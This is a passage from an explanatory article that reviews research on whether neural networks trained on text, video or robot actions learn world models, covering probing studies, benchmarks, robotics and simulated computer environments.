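Researchers trace the impossible streets to errors in the network's representation of the taxi's position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with about 244 main dimensions, so their representations overlap. On a long journey with the destination still far away, the signal for the taxi's position gets weaker and the noise gets stronger. The representation of another intersection can then become stronger than the correct one, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The 2024 test made this more likely, because its destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with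 9 in training.

If this explanation is right, reinforcing the correct position after every move should help the network. When the researchers did this, the share of test journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on the hardest detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so the explanation may not account for every failure.

This revises the 2024 result for one network but not for the other two. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7 per cent of intersections met the same standard, and the network never completed the hardest detours. The earlier probe had scored 91 per cent on this kind of network, but that score was an average over the moves in test journeys, so busy intersections can dominate it.

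Beckmann and colleagues also compared two smaller networks trained on random wandering. One learned only to predict the next turn, while the other also had to predict its own next internal state, much as LeCun recommends. Probes recovered 82 per cent of the street connections from the first and 95 per cent from the second. Despite its more accurate map, the second network was only slightly better at handling detours (78.5 against 77.5 per cent).

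### Orbits without gravity

A world model should also be useful for new tasks. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shape of their orbits. Newton's theory explained the orbits by a force, and people could then apply it to tides, comets and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

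They trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions match the facts: 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) They then gave it a little further training to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, that force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

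F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

The network's predictions were poor, though a network that had worked out gravity should have needed few examples. The researchers also used software to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The software found a different formula each time, and several didn't include distance. It found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

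The Othello results were similar. Vafa and colleagues gave networks small new tasks whose answers depended on the board, and checked whether they treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. A transformer (the design behind most LLMs) that had already learned to play legal moves was no better at this than an untrained one. Networks also tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT represents the board, because a network can use information for the task it trained on without relying on it when it learns something else.

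Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the failure with orbits largely on how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, so it had to learn that position 3,500 is next to position 3,501. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

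Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to past positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. The networks then predicted well, but still represented the shape of the orbit more accurately than the force. The last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions, which are enough to apply Newton's laws:

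next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet that moves from 0 to 3 along one axis in one step would reach 6 in the next if nothing pulled on it. If it only reaches 5, gravity accounts for the missing 1. The network's memory is too short for it to fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to learn how the planet accelerates. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read each kind of quantity.

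| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An ordinary network can learn a representation of gravitational force, though the researchers helped it considerably. They limited its memory to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they used a simpler problem in which every planet orbits the same central mass. The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately. Its model was good for the task it was given, and Newton's is better only if the network later has to do a different task.

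### What separates the successes from the failures

The training data seem to matter most. Training on random games or random routes produced good internal models, while training on expert games or efficient routes did not. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while a version trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship dataset was also much smaller, at about 140,000 games, so the quality of play may not be the only reason for the difference.

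A plausible explanation is that the shortest routes never include recovering from a wrong turn, so a network trained only on them can predict them without learning how most streets connect. Random journeys pass through the same corner in many directions, so the network would have to learn which streets meet there to predict the possible turns. This fits the argument that training on prediction favours a world model only as far as the model improves predictions.

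It is hard to say which kind of data ordinary text resembles. People mostly write for a purpose, as champions play for one, but they also describe mistakes, argue with one another and explain how to put things right. A 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, cited by Liu and colleagues, found a map of the world in a language model's representations of places. But the 2024 taxi study also tested LLMs on puzzles about the seating order of three people, with mixed results. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, however, it often gave different answers about what could follow, and scored 0.21 out of 1.

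GPT-4 is now old, and three-person puzzles are weak evidence about current models, but the weakness may persist. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others in which language models formed useful representations from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use them. Similarly, the taxi network got lost despite having a good map.

### What text teaches about the senses

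Colours, tastes and movements are harder to describe with symbols than Othello boards and street grids. In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were, from verbal or numerical descriptions alone. The models' ratings correlated with people's for all six kinds of sensation. When the researchers arranged the colours so that those the models rated as similar were close together, they got the colour wheel, in which violet leads back to red. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but this didn't reliably make its colour ratings more like people's.

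Text can therefore convey how sensations relate to one another. Xie and Alanwar compare a language to a codebook in which each word is an index to content in the mind of the person who looks it up. A network trained on enough text can learn which entries are close together, because people write that orange is a reddish yellow and that limes taste like lemons. Xie and Alanwar think the network can only infer the content from neighbouring entries, much as people born blind infer what animals look like.

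Other results suggest that text is less informative about the body. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words on many features. The models' ratings were closest to people's on non-sensory features, such as pleasantness. They were further off on sensory features, such as how a thing looks or smells, and furthest off on which parts of the body people use to interact with it. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. Casto and colleagues accept this as evidence that models trained only on text do poorly on sensory and bodily features, but add that researchers still disagree about which kinds of meaning text can capture.

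Ratings are also an indirect measure. A model could give the right rating for "lemon" because it has read that lemons are sour, without being able to do anything else with that fact. A more practical test is whether learning from text helps a network when it later receives images. In a study reported in 2025, Junlin Han and colleagues trained many language models on different mixtures of text, then connected them to a system that processes pictures. Models that had read more code, mathematics and academic writing were better at reasoning about what was in a picture, while recognising what was there depended more on the visual system and the images used in later training.

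### Grammar and reasoning in one network

The distinction between formal and functional competence, which Casto and colleagues use to compare GPT-2 with the brain's language network, comes from a 2024 paper by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and others. They argued that LLMs had largely mastered the rules of language (formal competence) but were still unreliable at using it to reason, recall facts or understand a situation (functional competence). They thought a model that used language as people do might need separate mechanisms for the two, as the brain has.

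The behavioural half of the argument quickly became outdated, since models now prove theorems. The half about mechanisms is still open, and researchers have tested it by looking inside models for a separation between language and reasoning. In 2025 Michael Hanna and colleagues located the parts of five LLMs that were responsible for ten tasks, some grammatical and some involving facts or reasoning. The parts for grammar hardly overlapped with those for reasoning, but the parts for different grammatical tasks hardly overlapped with each other either, so there was no single language network like the one in the brain. The parts that handled one grammatical task did better at other grammatical tasks than at reasoning, which is some sign of a shared mechanism.

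In the same year, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues got a more brain-like result using the neuroscientists' comparison of sentences with nonsense words. In 18 LLMs, they identified the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not. When they used similar methods to look for units specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people, they found them in only some models.

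The two studies define a mechanism differently, which may be why they disagree. It also isn't clear that formal and functional competence are separate. Casto and colleagues, three of whom helped introduce the distinction, now call the boundary between the two "somewhat elusive", especially for meaning. For example, knowing that "The fridge is in the apple" is odd might count as knowledge of how people use words or as knowledge of fridges.

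### Artificial aphasia

If language in a model resembles language in the brain, damaging the model might produce something like aphasia. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, using five small models with about a billion adjustable numbers each. They set between a quarter and all of the numbers in one component to zero, then asked the model to write, define words, answer questions about sentences and repeat phrases. Another AI model checked the 112,426 answers for symptoms of aphasia, such as unclear meaning, missing grammar and getting stuck on a phrase. It also checked 6,000 responses from people, most of whom had aphasia, in the same way.

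The damaged models produced every symptom on the list, but in different proportions and combinations from those seen in people with aphasia. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning, while damage to later ones caused more problems with fluency and the forms of words. Some damaged models resembled one type of aphasia more than others, as earlier studies had reported, but Roll and colleagues think those studies overstated the resemblance. They conclude that the patterns seen in patients probably depend on how the human brain is organised, and would not appear in just any damaged language system.

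Results from small models may also not apply to larger ones, which may have more ways to make up for disabled parts. In a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, disabling part of a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same pictures were difficult for people with aphasia and for a language model. Overall error rates can't show this, because two patients, or a patient and a model, can make the same proportion of mistakes on entirely different words. The researchers showed 175 pictures to 88 people with aphasia and to LLaVA, a language model with a visual system attached. They added random noise to the model's weights, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million answers.

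A person who wants to say "cat" has to find the word and then put its sounds together. A mistake in finding the word might produce "dog", while a mistake with the sounds might produce "mat". LLaVA outputs pieces of written words and never has to assemble sounds, so the researchers had predicted that it would resemble patients only in the first kind of mistake.

The prediction largely held. For six of the eight kinds of response, including correct answers and mistakes like "dog", the pictures that were hard for patients also tended to be hard for the model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations were 0.11 for words that merely sounded like the right one and 0.08 for invented words unlike the right one, neither distinguishable from chance. The six correlations are modest, and a correlation can be missing for other reasons, such as a kind of mistake being too rare to measure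 well. But the results suggest that word choice has something in common in the two systems, even though they are built and trained quite differently.

Neither study shows whether a model can think without language, because both examined only damage to language. The equivalent of S.A., the man who could calculate without grammar, would be a model that could still do arithmetic after losing its grammar. That is hard to test in a text-only model. S.A. could look at a pattern and point to the missing piece, but the model has to read the problem and write the answer with the same system that the researchers have damaged.

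## What systems trained on text, video and action can do

Researchers can also judge a network by what it can do. Systems that learn mainly from text, from video or from records of actions have all improved quickly, but at different tasks. The best systems now mix these sources, which makes it harder to tell which source is responsible for their abilities.

### Proofs and programs

Systems trained on text have produced their most impressive results in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that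 a computer can check, with no paper. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof. *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (News Made Clear, 2026) adds that explaining the argument to people is a separate job.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so the proof is correct regardless of how Claude arrived at it. But Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the result doesn't measure what Claude could have done alone.

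Writing a proof in Lean also resembles acting in an environment. The state is the list of statements still to prove, and an action is a step the prover enters. Lean then returns either a new list or an error message. A system that can predict which steps will shorten the list has learned how this small environment responds to its actions, and so has part of a world model.

Software is similar, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best public model had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person just under an hour. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

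In 2024 LeCun called LLMs no good at mathematics, but he has since changed his mind. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He added that most information in the real world is much harder to predict.

That explanation fits routine code better than it fits a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, because the next line of such a proof was not predictable. But mathematics has a finite set of symbols and a quick, reliable way to check whether an attempt has worked, and these may matter more than predictability.

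### Simple questions, many of them about pictures

The same models still make mistakes that a child might not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do so, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

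The researchers wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one of a few leading models sometimes got wrong. They also gave an initial version of each question to four people, who could use pen and paper but no calculator or search engine, and dropped the question if more than one person failed. The final set has 136 problems, each in four versions that differ in details such as names or layout.

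Eighteen models then answered every question six times without tools. From these answers the researchers calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four versions correctly four times in a row. The second measure is much stricter. A model that was right 99 per cent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right in only 85 per cent of families:

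0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

The table gives the results for five of the models. The last two columns use the stricter measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
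| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get about 70 per cent of families completely right. It does much better because most of its mistakes are on a few questions that it gets wrong every time.

The people in the study were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the final set of questions, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the researchers removed questions that people found hard and chose questions that earlier models failed. Nobody asked the people to answer each question 16 times, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

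Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). More than half of the counting errors were off by one or wrong in a single element. Pictures accompanied 58 per cent of the questions, so the models got picture questions wrong roughly twice as often as text-only questions. An AI model sorted the errors into these categories, and a second model from another company put the share due to perception at a similar 72 per cent.

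When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on mathematics and symbols rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on the stricter measure, while its score on vision rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. More reasoning can't recover an object, such as a mug, that the model failed to detect.

People and models also had different strengths. In a larger set of candidate questions, people scored highest on vision (84 per cent) and lowest on mathematics and symbols (76 per cent). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98 per cent on mathematics and 83 per cent on vision in the final set. Across 19 narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64.

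This is the pattern LeCun would expect from systems that learned from text first. But counting mugs tests perception rather than prediction. A person born blind would fail every picture question and still have a model of the world. Only four of the 136 families are about everyday physics. The gap is also shrinking fast. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on vision as Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra did nearly as well on vision as on the rest of the exam.

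Some of the other mistakes look more like the shortcuts researchers have found inside networks. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model ignored a changed detail in the question and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

### Learning from video

In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, the most thorough test so far of LeCun's plan to predict representations instead of pixels. Mahmoud Assran, LeCun and colleagues first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with no text. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to learn the effects of the arm's movements.

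The researchers gave the system a picture of the result they wanted. It planned its movements as LeCun proposes, by comparing their predicted results with the picture. The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and compared it with Octo, a system trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
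| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The success rates are low by factory standards, but the arms were in unfamiliar rooms and nobody had trained V-JEPA 2 for these tasks. It also planned each movement in about 16 seconds. Planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, took about four minutes per movement and never managed to move a cup or a box to a new place. This supports LeCun's view that a robot is better off not predicting every visible detail. However, for tasks with several steps, the researchers also had to give V-JEPA 2 pictures of the intermediate stages, and the system was sensitive to where they put the camera.

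World models have been more successful in games, where systems can practise easily. The survey *World Models* describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman performance in several games without knowing the rules. It learned to predict only what it needed for planning, such as which moves were promising and who was likely to win. MuZero used no language, but its skill was confined to the games it had practised.

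In September 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Dreamer 4, which they applied to the much more open world of the video game Minecraft. Finding a diamond there takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model without playing the real game. When the researchers tested it in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron one in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

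Dreamer 4 needed the players' key presses for only about 100 hours of its Minecraft video to learn most of what actions do. It could learn the rest of the game's behaviour from video alone. If the physical world works the same way, a robot might need only a little experience of its own in addition to watching a lot of video, as LeCun has long hoped.

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a typed description into a scene that the user can walk around, generated at 24 frames a second. The scenes stayed consistent for a few minutes, and the system retained details for about a minute after they left view. These durations are impressive for a network with no explicit map of the scene, but too short for an agent to practise most household jobs.

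Video generators can also solve some puzzles that nobody trained them for. In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 a picture of a maze and asked it to produce a video of a red square moving to the exit without crossing the walls. It solved 78 per cent of mazes five squares wide in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3 did worse on puzzles where it had to work out a rotation or a reflection from an example.

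The comparison with a language model depended on how the researchers presented the maze. Given small mazes as text characters, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3, but it struggled with pictures of the same mazes.

Veo 3 learned from videos with written captions, so it isn't the kind of video system that Rothschild said would prove him wrong. The product also includes a language model that rewrites the user's instructions, although the researchers found that Gemini alone could not reliably solve several of the puzzles. Veo 3's performance on a small maze over ten attempts is far from general reasoning.

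In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero said they had shown that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. This would be good evidence that size can't make up for the wrong data. But a network can have an accurate internal map and still act badly, like the one that got lost in Manhattan, so the comparison should also include tasks that both systems can attempt.

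### Roads and kitchens

LeCun prefers to judge machines by everyday abilities, and has often said that no robot matches a house cat. In Seoul he returned to his example of the teenage driver and said that nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He added that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*.

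Engineers rate driverless cars by levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but a person has to supervise. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and a Level 5 car, the kind LeCun had in mind, would have no such limits. Waymo, a sister company of Google, already carries passengers in Level 4 taxis in several American cities. In 2025 its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than people driving in the same places.

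LeCun is therefore right about Level 5, but his example conflates how quickly a driver learns with how well it drives afterwards. The teenager learns far faster than the Waymo, but the Waymo is safer. If intelligence is the ability to learn something new from little experience, the teenager is more intelligent, though a passenger would care more about safety.

Limits on where a car drives can affect how soon its driving system is released. According to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026), Hyundai's Level 4 taxis are launching in the United States, but its personal cars with "Level 2++" assistance, a marketing term for an advanced form of Level 2, won't arrive until 2028. One likely reason the more capable system comes first is that a taxi company can choose the streets, maintain the sensors and keep staff on call, while a car's owner may drive it anywhere.

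Some experimental driving systems combine a world model with chain-of-thought reasoning, a step-by-step method adapted from language models. They reason in internal representations rather than sentences. *World Models* describes one, LCDrive, that alternates between proposing an action and predicting its result, and compares several possible futures before choosing one. Another, FutureX, makes such predictions only when the traffic is complicated enough to need them.

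Homes are harder for robots than streets, because every kitchen is different and nearly every job involves touching things. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. Its model, π0.5, had learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in around 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web. The robot could put dishes in a sink or make a bed, though not reliably. The company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, and offered to have employees control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned.

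Such robots can't yet do what the ten-year-old in LeCun's example does. Of the abilities this section covers, machines remain furthest behind people at physical work in unfamiliar places.

### Robots that start from a language model

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, and so are many of the other leading robot systems. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is a simple example of how they work. The developers started with a model that had learned from text and captioned pictures on the web. They divided each part of a robot's movement, such as how far the hand moves to the left, into 256 steps, so that eight whole numbers could describe what the arm should do next. The model then learned to output those numbers as if they were words.

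RT-2's developers also measured how much worse the robot did without the earlier training. They tested several versions on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The table shows how often the robot succeeded using models with 5 billion and 55 billion adjustable numbers.

| Training | 5 billion | 55 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 9% | not tested |
| Web data first, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
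| Web data first, then web and robot data together | 44% | 63% |

Without the web data, the smaller model lost most of its ability to handle anything new. With the data, the robot could follow instructions that appeared in none of the robot recordings, such as moving a banana to the number that is the sum of two and one. But the developers found that web data did not teach the robot new movements, and only helped it apply movements it already knew to new objects and requests. This fits the idea that language helps a system decide what to do, while knowledge of how to do it comes from somewhere else.

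The experiment can't separate the effect of language from that of sight, because the web data included both. Removing it took away what the model had learned about how bananas look as well as what "banana" means. The π0.5 paper reports a narrower test, which left out web data but kept the data from other robots. The robot got worse mainly at following instructions about kinds of object it had not encountered before.

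The Dreamer 4 experiments provide a comparison in the other direction. Researchers trained several agents to imitate the Minecraft players, some starting from Gemma 3, a model that had learned from text and pictures, and others from Dreamer's own world model. The agents that started from the world model did better, and practising inside it improved them further. Researchers have rarely tested both kinds of preparation on the same task. However, the world model had learned from Minecraft and Gemma from the web, so the world model's advantage may partly come from training on the same game.

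General web training brought a large benefit in the RT-2 experiments, but in the Dreamer experiments it was no substitute for a model of the particular environment. These results are compatible because RT-2's tests were full of new objects and requests, where broad knowledge helps. Minecraft always has the same rules, so a system that has learned them well can use them throughout.

Researchers increasingly want both. Zhu describes world-action models, which learn to predict actions and their results together. With the bar again read as "given", the rules of probability split that prediction into two parts:

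P(action, next observation | history) = P(action | history) × P(next observation | history, action)

The first part determines the robot's actions, which is what an ordinary vision-language-action model learns to do. The second part is a world model. Video without recorded actions can help train the second part, and demonstrations can train both, so the developer can use more kinds of data.

Even LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to combine the two approaches. Quentin Garrido, a researcher there, said in Seoul in October 2026 that robots in real factories need a world model to predict the results of actions and a vision-language-action model to select movements quickly. As an example of what research had achieved, he cited a 70 per cent success rate on robot tasks (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*), but that rate would be too low for an assembly line.

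The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that models built on language belong in the study of world modelling because they also capture something of how events follow one another. It adds that relying on them alone often limits how far ahead a robot can predict and reason. Among the systems it lists, the earlier Dreamer models learned only from video and actions, but many newer systems also learned from language.

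### Language models that simulate computers

Alibaba's language model *Qwen-AgentWorld* allows a cleaner test of what world-model training adds. The team took a language model that could already use tools, trained it to predict a computer environment's next response, and then gave it ordinary tasks without further preparation. During this prediction training, the model made one prediction at a time and never used a tool.

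| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Harder software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Collecting facts from the web (WideSearch) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Everyday digital chores (Claw-Eval) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL v4) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last two kinds of task were missing from the world-model training, so the model had learned something more general than how particular programs behave. In another experiment, the team used only terminal sessions for the final stage of training, and the model also got better at predicting search results, the output of software tools and the effects of changing code.

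One task shows how prediction helped. A mail server kept rejecting messages to an unknown recipient. Before the extra training, the model assumed that the server would look up where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed. It kept adjusting the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first, and changed the list of recipients. Across many such tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

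This resembles Craik's idea of trying out actions on an internal model. However, the table only compares the same model before and after extra training, so any comparable amount of practice at careful reasoning might have produced some of the improvement.

The team also had other agents practise in the world model. For web searches, the model invented fictional worlds, such as a future in which 430 people have moved to Mars, and made up search results consistent with them. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to learn to search. After this practice, one agent's score on real searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that practised for as long with a real search engine reached 45.6.

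The simulated search engine's advantage seems to come from its instructions, since an imitation can't be more realistic than the original. It was told to leave the full answer out of its search summaries, so the agent had to open the pages and read them. The agent that used a real search engine often found the answer in the summary and learned to open fewer pages. In a similar comparison with software tools, an agent that practised in a simulator without such instructions scored slightly lower on one test than before (31.5 against 32.4), while one that practised under deliberately difficult conditions scored higher (36.1).

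The largest version of the simulator scored only 58.7 out of 100 when judges compared its predictions with what the real environment had returned. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 58.3, and the same Qwen model before its world-model training scored 54.7. All models were worst at predicting search results, which depend on a web that keeps changing. An agent can evidently learn from a world model that is often wrong, as long as the model's mistakes don't matter much for the skill being learned.

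### Unequal conditions

Systems trained on text are ahead in mathematics and programming, while those trained on video and action still have trouble handling cups. The comparison is uneven, because developers have had far more data and money to work with on text. V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from 62 hours of robot recordings, and π0.5 from 400 hours of work in homes, whereas an LLM learns from much of what people have put online. Video is plentiful, but most of it has no record of the actions that produced it.

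Some successes are also easier to check. Lean can reject a thousand false proofs in the time a person takes to put a fallen cup back on the table, and a program's tests can run all night. Zhu points out that robots in the real world can't easily reset and repeat an attempt, whereas a language model practising mathematics can. The contrast between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a robot that drops a box may therefore have less to do with language than with how quickly each system gets feedback on its errors.

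If this is the main reason, systems should next improve at physical tasks that can be simulated accurately with little compute, whichever kind of data the systems learned from first. Slow progress on those tasks would suggest that the physical world is hard for some deeper reason, as LeCun believes.

All of these approaches now combine different kinds of training. Leading language models also learn from images and from trial and error, and video generators learn from captions. Even V-JEPA 2, whose visual system was trained without text, could answer questions about videos only after its developers connected it to a language model. The combined system then answered them better than other models of its size, including ones whose visual systems had learned from captions.
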